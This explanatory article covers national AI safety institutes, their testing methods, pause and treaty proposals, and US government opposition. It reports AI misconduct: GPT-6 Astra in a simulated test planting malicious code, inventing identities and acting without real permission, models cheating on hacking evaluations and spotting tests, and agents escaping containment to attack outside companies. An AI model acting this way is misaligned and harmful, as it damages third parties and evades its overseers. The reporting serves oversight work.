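# National AI safety institutes and the American companies that a pause in AI development would stop

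## What national AI safety institutes do and what powers they have

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States created the first two in 2023, and Canada, France, Singapore and several other countries have followed. Their staff try to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it might act in ways its operators never intended. They give their results to the company that built the model and to their own government, and publish some of them.

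Some proposals would go further and let the institutes order a pause, which is a temporary, binding stop to the training or release of a model or class of models. A typical institute cannot do this today. Most of the companies a pause would stop are American, so the United States has more at stake than any other country. Institutes in other countries rely on those same companies for the models they test.

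### Frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, so the group changes as models improve. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science for people who test models, describes frontier models as those with "cutting-edge capabilities".

One rough way to count these companies is to see which have published a frontier safety policy, a document setting out the dangerous capabilities a developer looks for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research group METR, lists twelve companies with such policies. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (based in London but owned by Google), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and the small company Magic. The others are Naver of South Korea,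 G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada. This is a generous count, since Nvidia, for instance, mostly sells chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the strongest models.

METR's list includes no Chinese companies, although DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI all train capable models. These companies often release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well on tests of hacking ability as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

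### Origins and changes of name

Early in 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), as Kraus recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025). The United States launched its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. By February 2024 the British staff had begun testing models before their release, and that April the two institutes announced an agreement to test models jointly and share research, access and experts, according to AISI's *Blog*.

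The British and American governments both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. The British body became the AI Security Institute shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris. It also announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The headline of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

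Kraus treats both changes as part of a wider retreat from AI safety among liberal democracies, but allows that the British one may be little more than a rebranding. The British institute's later work mostly supports this milder reading. It has continued to test models for hacking ability, willingness to sabotage safety research and weak safeguards, and the work it dropped was peripheral. The American change was more fundamental because it altered whom the body is meant to serve.

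The US centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026) already uses the new name. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general, so the name does not mean that the centre confines itself to machines cleverer than people.

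The official description of the centre's work is on the page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST calls the centre industry's "primary point of contact" within the US government for the testing of commercial systems, and gives it six tasks:

- It works on guidelines for security and helps industry develop voluntary standards.
- It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
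- It compares American systems with those of adversaries and follows the state of international competition.
- It looks for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems.
- It coordinates testing with other parts of government, among them the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.
- It represents US interests abroad, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

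That sixth task dates from the 2025 reorganisation. A body whose job includes resisting foreign regulation is an unlikely partner for a foreign institute that wants to restrain an American model. The centre's priorities in March 2026 had the same slant, with the adoption of AI across the US economy first and an international environment that favours American AI second (NIST, 2026).

The centre is also small and unsettled. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems.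 It has since published draft guidance under its new name, including one document open for comment until February 2027.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, had reported a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that the government could alter or mute unwelcome findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could give the centre more standing and perhaps more money.

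### How a pre-deployment test works

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model before its developer releases it. The testing starts with an agreement, which the company is free to refuse. The American institute signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. AISI calls its own work with those companies "voluntary collaborations". Microsoft made agreements with both governments in 2026. The companies also benefit from these agreements, and Microsoft wrote in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that government expertise, together with its own experience of running AI at scale, would help it anticipate national security risks and build public trust.

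The earliest joint tests by the UK and US institutes show how they typically evaluate models. They published an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 a month later. The Claude test covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards, according to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site. Testers set the model tasks to carry out as an agent, tried to get round its safeguards, and compared its results with those of the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models. A score alone is a poor measure of danger, so officials need such comparisons to judge how much a new model adds to what people can already do with older ones.

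Once an agreement is in place, the quality of the access testers get varies a good deal. Ordinary access through an interface gives them what customers get, which is too little for many purposes. Testers can't measure what a model knows about pathogens if it refuses to discuss them, and an attacker may find a way round the refusal. Testers therefore ask for versions without the usual refusals or filters, and for a view of the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. They also need time. When OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra for release in 2026, the private evaluator Apollo Research had three days with the model, with the chain of thought visible on two of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because the window was short and the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably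 in a test.

Deep access also creates risks. AISI tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. During one routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later traced an attack to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and tightened the security of its test environment.

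The tests for dangerous capabilities are mostly sets of tasks with checkable answers. In cybersecurity, the simplest are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In harder ones, the model must complete a long series of steps to attack a whole simulated network. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of AISI's simulations.

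Much of the skill in testing a model is elicitation, or getting the model to perform as well as it can. A poor prompt or a tight limit on computing power makes a model look weaker than it is, and AISI found that raising the limits changed both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. AISI also found cheating by models in all of its hacking evaluations, which gives evaluators good reason to read the records of what a model did as well as its score.

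### The 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra

Besides Astra's capabilities, AISI tested what the model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. It built a new test around supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in a component that other people's software depends on. Astra was given difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting, where other language models produced the responses to everything it tried to do. In the simulation, earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident.

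OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document issued with the model to describe its tests and safeguards, includes the institute's findings. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra behaved in the forbidden way in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. It wrote malicious code as a contribution to an outside project, invented false identities, and made honest contributions first to win the maintainers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. Astra often asked the user for permission, but in some cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In a separate test, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

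It is unclear how much this reveals about Astra's behaviour outside the laboratory. The model's reasoning often included the possibility that the setting was a simulation, and sometimes cited real flaws in it. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real settings. AISI pointed this out and began follow-up experiments. It also noted that in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their limits.

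OpenAI included AISI's summary of the results in the system card on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. AISI published its own account on 28 September, reporting that Astra carried out such attacks in simulation more often than previous OpenAI models had.

OpenAI's own testing gave a different result. The company placed two vulnerable services as bait beside very hard hacking tasks and counted how often a model attacked them. Its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4 per cent of runs at the highest effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that this was limited evidence about other situations, and AISI's test supports that caution. The two results are compatible because the tests gave the model different opportunities to misbehave. But anyone who saw only OpenAI's figure would have thought Astra safer in this respect than AISI found it to be.

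The company decides how to act on the findings. OpenAI judges its models against its own Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties levels of capability to required safeguards. Two days before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability, but that the safeguards were sufficient for release. By then it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It had also stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and had held back some larger training runs for longer. OpenAI chose when to begin and end these pauses.

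### The international network

In November 2024 the US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

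The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, with companies and civil society groups present. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members showed each other their tools, discussed the difficulty of testing AI agents, and completed their first best practice document. Several members have also written on narrower questions. The Canadian institute, for example, argued for openness about methods and results, except where details could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard.

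The best practice document is a manual for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer. It builds on an earlier NIST guide and covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. Evaluators should first decide why the test is needed and exactly what it will measure, then choose tasks that measure it. They need to check any automatic grader against human judgement on a sample of answers. They also have to work on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can, and record each change to the method so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

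For anyone considering a pause, the gaps in the document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science matter more than what it covers. It does not cover attempts to defeat safeguards, most testing of agents, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, or studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a harmful task. AISI's Astra test falls outside it on two of these grounds. The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it gives the ten members common advice on how to run one kind of test but no shared view of which result would make a model too dangerous to release. The members intend to address agents next.

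Nor does the Network have any authority over companies. It issues advice, which a developer or a member government may ignore.

### What the institutes can compel

The British and American bodies are the two that have jointly tested the most prominent models. They differ far more in resources than in legal power.

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| **Current name** | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
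| **Budget** | Roughly $80 million a year, from the ratio that ABC News gives | $10 million a year |
| **Staff** | More than 100 technical staff | A "tiny" division, with no permanent director |
| **Legal basis** | A directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | An office within NIST; a bill to put it into law was before Congress in June 2026 |
| **Access to models** | Voluntary, including tests before release | Voluntary agreements with developers |
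| **Power to compel** | None over access or release | None over access or release |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the bill. The House science committee approved it in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would establish the centre in law, making it harder for a Commerce Secretary to rename or reorganise.

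In its report on the centre, the Associated Press drew a comparison with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then sets national standards. An AI safety institute tests models and publishes some of the results, but it does not set national standards. If its staff concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, they could tell the developer, their minister and perhaps the public, but they could not forbid the release.

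The institutes are still useful. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-release tests, and that several other national institutes use its free testing software. A company that learns of a flaw before release has an interest in fixing it. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the US centre more money and support.

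But all of this depends on the companies' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and that only legislation could change this. In September 2026 the institute lost its early access for 17 days after the White House asked developers to hold new models back. The European Union is the main exception among the Network's members, because its AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers over general-purpose models on the EU market.

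## The case for giving institutes the power to pause development

Supporters of this power argue that advanced AI could do harm that no country can keep outside its borders. They say the companies and states competing to build it will not stop alone, because whoever stops falls behind. In their view, a pause therefore has to bind all of them at once, and a body they trust has to be able to call it. Supporters see the national institutes as the obvious candidates because they already test the models. The argument also depends on tests good enough to show when a pause is justified, and this is its weakest part.

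### Why a stop would have to bind everyone

Only some of AI's dangers cross borders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the agreements that researchers and campaigners had proposed since 2023. The risks it lists include bias and unreliability, but also cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that people can no longer control. A country can deal with a biased hiring tool through its own law, but a pathogen or a self-spreading attack on computer networks would reach countries that had no say over the model behind it. AI has already done harm outside the company that developed it, on a small scale. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least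 two outside companies.

The likelihood of the worst outcomes is a matter of judgement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences. In it, 38 per cent gave at least a one in ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, think that governments should not accept odds anywhere near that. They point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. A pause becomes harder to justify the smaller one thinks the chance is.

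The claim about competition is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all stopped. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) accepts that companies and countries will not risk their advantage for long unless others do the same. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which is close to the gap AISI measured in 2026. Some companies have stopped alone, as OpenAI did in 2026, but only briefly and on terms they set themselves.

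Developers know their models best, but they have an interest in finding them safe, which is a reason to let a public body decide when to pause. A standing body could also act faster than a legislature. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A parliament that began drafting a law when a dangerous model appeared would probably finish long after the model was released.

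The principle that a bad enough test result should stop development is not very controversial among specialists. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers coordinate pauses based on tests. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that the leading companies should pause if sufficiently dangerous capabilities were found. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as sufficiently dangerous and who decides.

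### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues ended their review, published in March 2025, by proposing a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which development would continue unless the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable.

The procedure starts with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rules apply. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation performed by a chip. More computation has tended to produce more capable models, so the threshold can serve as a first filter for models that may be dangerous. It is also fairly easy to enforce, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Scholefield and colleagues do not propose a figure. They would let the institutes set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it, perhaps with other measures added.

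Cloud companies would have to check who their customers are and report how much computation each one uses. A government could then spot a company training above the threshold. Customs records, remote monitoring of data centres and inspections would help catch anyone who tried to hide such training.

Once a model was above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would test it throughout development, not just shortly before release, at intervals the institutes approved. With the deepest access, testers could examine the model's weights and internal activity, and train it further to see what it can be made to do. Accredited private firms could separately check the developer's security, its procedures for managing risk, and how much priority its staff give to safety in practice.

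If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the treaty's member states would have to make sure its development stopped. Ideally the rules would cover military models as well as commercial ones.

Enforcement stays with each state because an institute has no power over companies, least of all foreign ones. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, so a finding by the British or Japanese institute would stop their work only if the US government gave the order. Scholefield and colleagues write that the treaty could be effective only if the United States and China were parties to it.

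The proposal is an outline that leaves several of the hardest decisions open. Scholefield and colleagues write as though the institutes would decide together, but they do not specify whether the host country's institute has the last word, whether a majority is enough, or what happens when two institutes disagree. Disagreement is likely even among competent testers acting in good faith. For instance, OpenAI's and AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra gave different impressions of the model.

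Secrecy may prevent institutes from running the most intrusive tests on models from outside their own jurisdiction. They would then have to accept one another's results. The US centre would judge most of the leading models, and other governments would have to decide whether to believe its findings. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work.

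The wording also doesn't settle what happens when tests are inconclusive. One sentence requires the institutes to be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but under the next, development stops if they "determine" that it does. Many tests will leave them neither convinced of safety nor sure of danger, as Apollo Research found with Astra. Development of such a model would stop under the first standard but continue under the second. It is also unclear what a developer would have to do to get a pause lifted.

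### Proposals that would stop development first

MIRI's researchers want to restrict training before any test shows a dangerous result. The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP from the start. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council. The agreement aims to delay artificial superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

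Supporters of this power want to pause development early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and by the time a test reveals the danger, the model already exists. Governments would then have to control how people use that model as well as how companies train its successors.

This ban would start well below the current frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both exceed the limit, and far stronger models have since appeared. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and imposes extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI's researchers would forbid training at a tenth of that threshold.

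Any fixed threshold also becomes looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the 10²⁴ limit after about fifteen months, when the computation needed would have fallen fourfold. MIRI's researchers would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, though they concede that this is controversial and normally a bad idea. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on the institutes to lower the threshold in time. Some researchers think regulators would need to revise such thresholds every couple of months.

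A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which shares its name with a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes in more detail how an outside body could order a pause. Its thresholds are the same, with an additional limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training of an existing model. Without that limit, a company could keep improving a permitted model in stages. Each state would report planned runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new international agency and hand over the training code. If the agency did not reply within 30 days or give notice that it needed longer, the run could begin. The agency could also ask for copies of the model during training. If it found worrying capabilities or behaviour, it could order a pause in that run or a whole class of runs until it judged them safe.

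PauseAI would set a higher threshold but a very demanding condition for crossing it. Under the October 2024 version of its proposal, nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless its safety could be guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, had more than a trillion parameters, or could be expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve both large training runs and releases, and every member of the United Nations would sign the agreement. PauseAI accepts that safety may never be guaranteed, in which case the ban would be permanent.

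| Proposal | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025)** | No figure; the institutes would set one | Tests during development, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | The institutes judge and the states enforce |
| **MIRI agreement (2025)** | 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring from 10²²; a ban from 10²⁴ | A coalition whose council starts with the United States and China |
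| **If Anyone Builds It draft** | 10²² and 10²⁴; 10²³ for post-training | Review from 10²²; a ban from 10²⁴, or from 10²³ for post-training | A new international agency, which can order a pause |
| **PauseAI (2024)** | 10²⁵, or either of two other measures | No training unless safety can be guaranteed | A new international agency |

Only the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would give the decision to the national institutes. It is also the most permissive of the four, since a company could train a model of any size as long as the institutes found its risk acceptable. That makes it easier for a government to sign, but it also makes the treaty depend much more on the quality of the tests.

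### The developers' own calls in 2026

By 2026 some of the companies that a pause would stop were asking for a slower pace. In June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, as Axios reported. By then its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

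Anthropic wanted all the leading developers to slow down, with a credible way to show that they had. It gave few details beyond a comparison with treaties on nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that the call did not seem genuine. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the call as part of a longer effort to build a safety narrative that strengthens the company's market position.

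The statement "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, drew much wider support. Fortune (2026) reported that its signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 employees of frontier developers among them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. This is less than a pause, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text does not call for a stop.

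"Pacing" has since become the usual word, and people use it for different things. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows how it would work, although he prefers it to a pause. He thinks a country that halted AI progress would probably have to resume later from a worse position.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was that, in the attack by OpenAI's agents, a group of them had worked together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

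The essay, published in September, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei said explicitly that none of this meant halting training.

Amodei likened the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint to Fortune (2026) about the temporary slowdowns that companies had announced by early September. He wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify instead of ad hoc decisions. Both criticisms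 support some kind of legal power, though not necessarily an international one.

In November, Amodei (2026) moved some way towards supporting such a power in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still describes stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because its benefits are so large. But he also wants the US government to be able to block the release, training or internal use of any model that presents an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland (2026) quotes this passage and agrees with it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. An order that blocks a model's training is a pause, so Amodei's objection is really to a general halt.

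The essay came with news that Anthropic had delayed its next model. The company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights first, as Amodei explains in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

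Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, think the six-week delay will make little difference to safety. Using their model, they estimate that it will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and so does most of the work that leads to stronger models. The delay may still be a real commercial sacrifice, but it gives everyone else very little extra time.

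The same group expects more from limits on research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

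These forecasts are uncertain, and the forecasters favour a much longer halt than Amodei does. But the forecasts point to a possible weakness in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. If an institute can stop only the model it has found dangerous, the company can continue the research that leads to the next one.

### Whether a test can justify a pause

A power to stop development is of little use without a way to judge when to use it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, treats the ability to restrain development and the ability to evaluate its risks as separate requirements for safety. The treaty would make it possible to restrain development, but decisions about when to do so would have to rest mostly on the institutes' tests.

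A model passes a test for a dangerous capability by showing that it has that capability. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about viruses, for instance, is much easier than helping a novice make a virus.

Suppose that 5 models in 100 could really help a novice make a biological weapon, and that a test of biological knowledge flags all 5, along with 30 harmless models that know a lot of biology. The 65 models it doesn't flag are all safe, but an institute that paused every flagged model would be wrong six times out of seven.

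This example assumes, too generously, that the test never misses a dangerous model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A model may fail a task that it could complete with better elicitation. Some of the five dangerous models could therefore be among the 65 that failed.

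AISI gave a similar warning about its own field in a July 2026 briefing, advising officials to consider how much computing power testers had used before relying on an estimate of a model's hacking ability. It added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An institute with little money may therefore find less danger because it cannot afford thorough tests. The US centre, with its much smaller budget, would be in that position.

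In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that the science was too new for independent tests to certify a system as safe. Testing has improved since then, but models have also become better at detecting when they are being tested, a problem that made AISI's results for Astra harder to interpret.

Righetti proposes starting from the decision and working backwards to the test that would justify it. To find out whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build, researchers could run a randomised controlled trial in which only one of two groups of non-experts had the model's help. A large difference between the groups would be far more persuasive than the model's score on a biology exam, but such trials would be slow and expensive.

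When the evidence is this ambiguous, a great deal depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the institutes must prove that a model is dangerous, most models will go ahead, including some that should not. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who proposed their own treaty in 2023, want developers to provide evidence of safety instead, as companies in other high-risk industries must. Ideally, they would require a developer to show that it understands how its model reaches its conclusions. They admit that nobody can do this yet, and would accept a broader assessment showing that risks stay below a set level.

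A good reason to put the burden on developers is that a needless pause would waste time and money, mostly in the United States, whereas some of the harms in question could not be undone. But if the institutes applied that standard strictly today, hardly any frontier model would meet it. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would then work much like MIRI's ban, although the treaty's supporters present it as a way to let most development continue.

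### Safety cases and audits

Supporters of the treaty can reply that the institutes need not rely on tests alone, because they could also require a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer identifies the hazards, works out how each might cause harm, and shows what keeps the risk below a limit. For a weak model, the argument may simply be that it cannot do serious damage. AISI has published a template for this kind of argument about hacking, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. For a more capable model, the developer would need evidence that the safeguards hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities.

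Other industries can sometimes set a numerical limit on risk. The US nuclear regulator aims for new reactors to have a less than one in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the chance that a model escapes human control, so an AI safety case still rests largely on expert judgement.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that no one knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Companies and governments would be under heavy pressure to keep going, so auditors would probably approve weak arguments, and dangerous development would continue with official approval. Westover also fears that waiting to stop until models are dangerous would be too late. For example, a rival could steal a company's methods before the company had built anything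 dangerous.

The treaty partly addresses that last concern because it would add audits of security and governance, which are easier to do well. An auditor who breaks into a company's systems has shown that its security is inadequate, whatever its models can do. To check a company's safety culture, auditors could copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, read the procedures and interview staff about how they treat risk.

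Anthropic's delay is a useful precedent. The company held back a training run because its security and alignment work fell short of the standard it wanted for the next generation of models, without waiting for a dangerous test result. An institute could apply the same reasoning to any developer, and would have firmer grounds than a disputed test score. However, Scholefield and colleagues do not specify whether a failed security or governance audit would be enough to trigger a pause. Their pause provision refers only to the risk a model poses. If they widened it, the institutes could act on poor security without first establishing what a model can do.

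Real incidents are another kind of evidence. Scholefield and colleagues think people may respond only to concrete harm, and want the law to require companies to report such harm. Westover thinks the break-ins by OpenAI's agents and the companies' own security failures already show that development at full speed is unsafe.

Lifland shares Westover's low opinion of current risk assessment, and he expects that any power to block models would lead to disputed judgements and many other problems. He supports such a power anyway, because the alternative is to trust the companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work on the public's behalf.

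## The US government's case against outside control of American companies

Amodei and Lifland want the US government to be able to block a dangerous model. President Donald Trump has not sought that power from Congress, and he rejects any international version of it. The case for his position is that a pause would hurt the United States more than any other country, let China catch up, and give foreign officials control over companies whose losses they would not share, and that it is unnecessary because American agencies can already deal with the risks.

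Trump and his allies have made most of this case in public, though in pieces. The part about foreign officials is a reconstruction, because Trump has not spelled it out himself. It is probably the best argument for his hostility to international control.

### Trump's position in September 2026

On 22 September Trump used his speech to the UN General Assembly to reject international control of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme". Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI* (2026) quotes the passage at length. He said that whoever wins in AI "wins", that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", and that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He also said that law enforcement would rein things in if necessary, but moments later promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in".

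Trump also said that the people predicting disaster from AI were the same people who had warned about global warming. Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, points out that Trump falsely calls climate change a hoax and has twice pulled the United States out of the Paris Agreement. Any government negotiating an AI treaty with the United States would have to wonder whether the next president would keep to it.

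The speech came ten days after Amodei's essay on slowing down. Trump had already replied online that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Ayobami, 2026, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI*). *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in the same post he claimed "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled out Amodei by name. His administration has used such power against Anthropic more than once, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Trump evidently does not object to government power over AI companies as long as his own government holds it and can decide when to use it.

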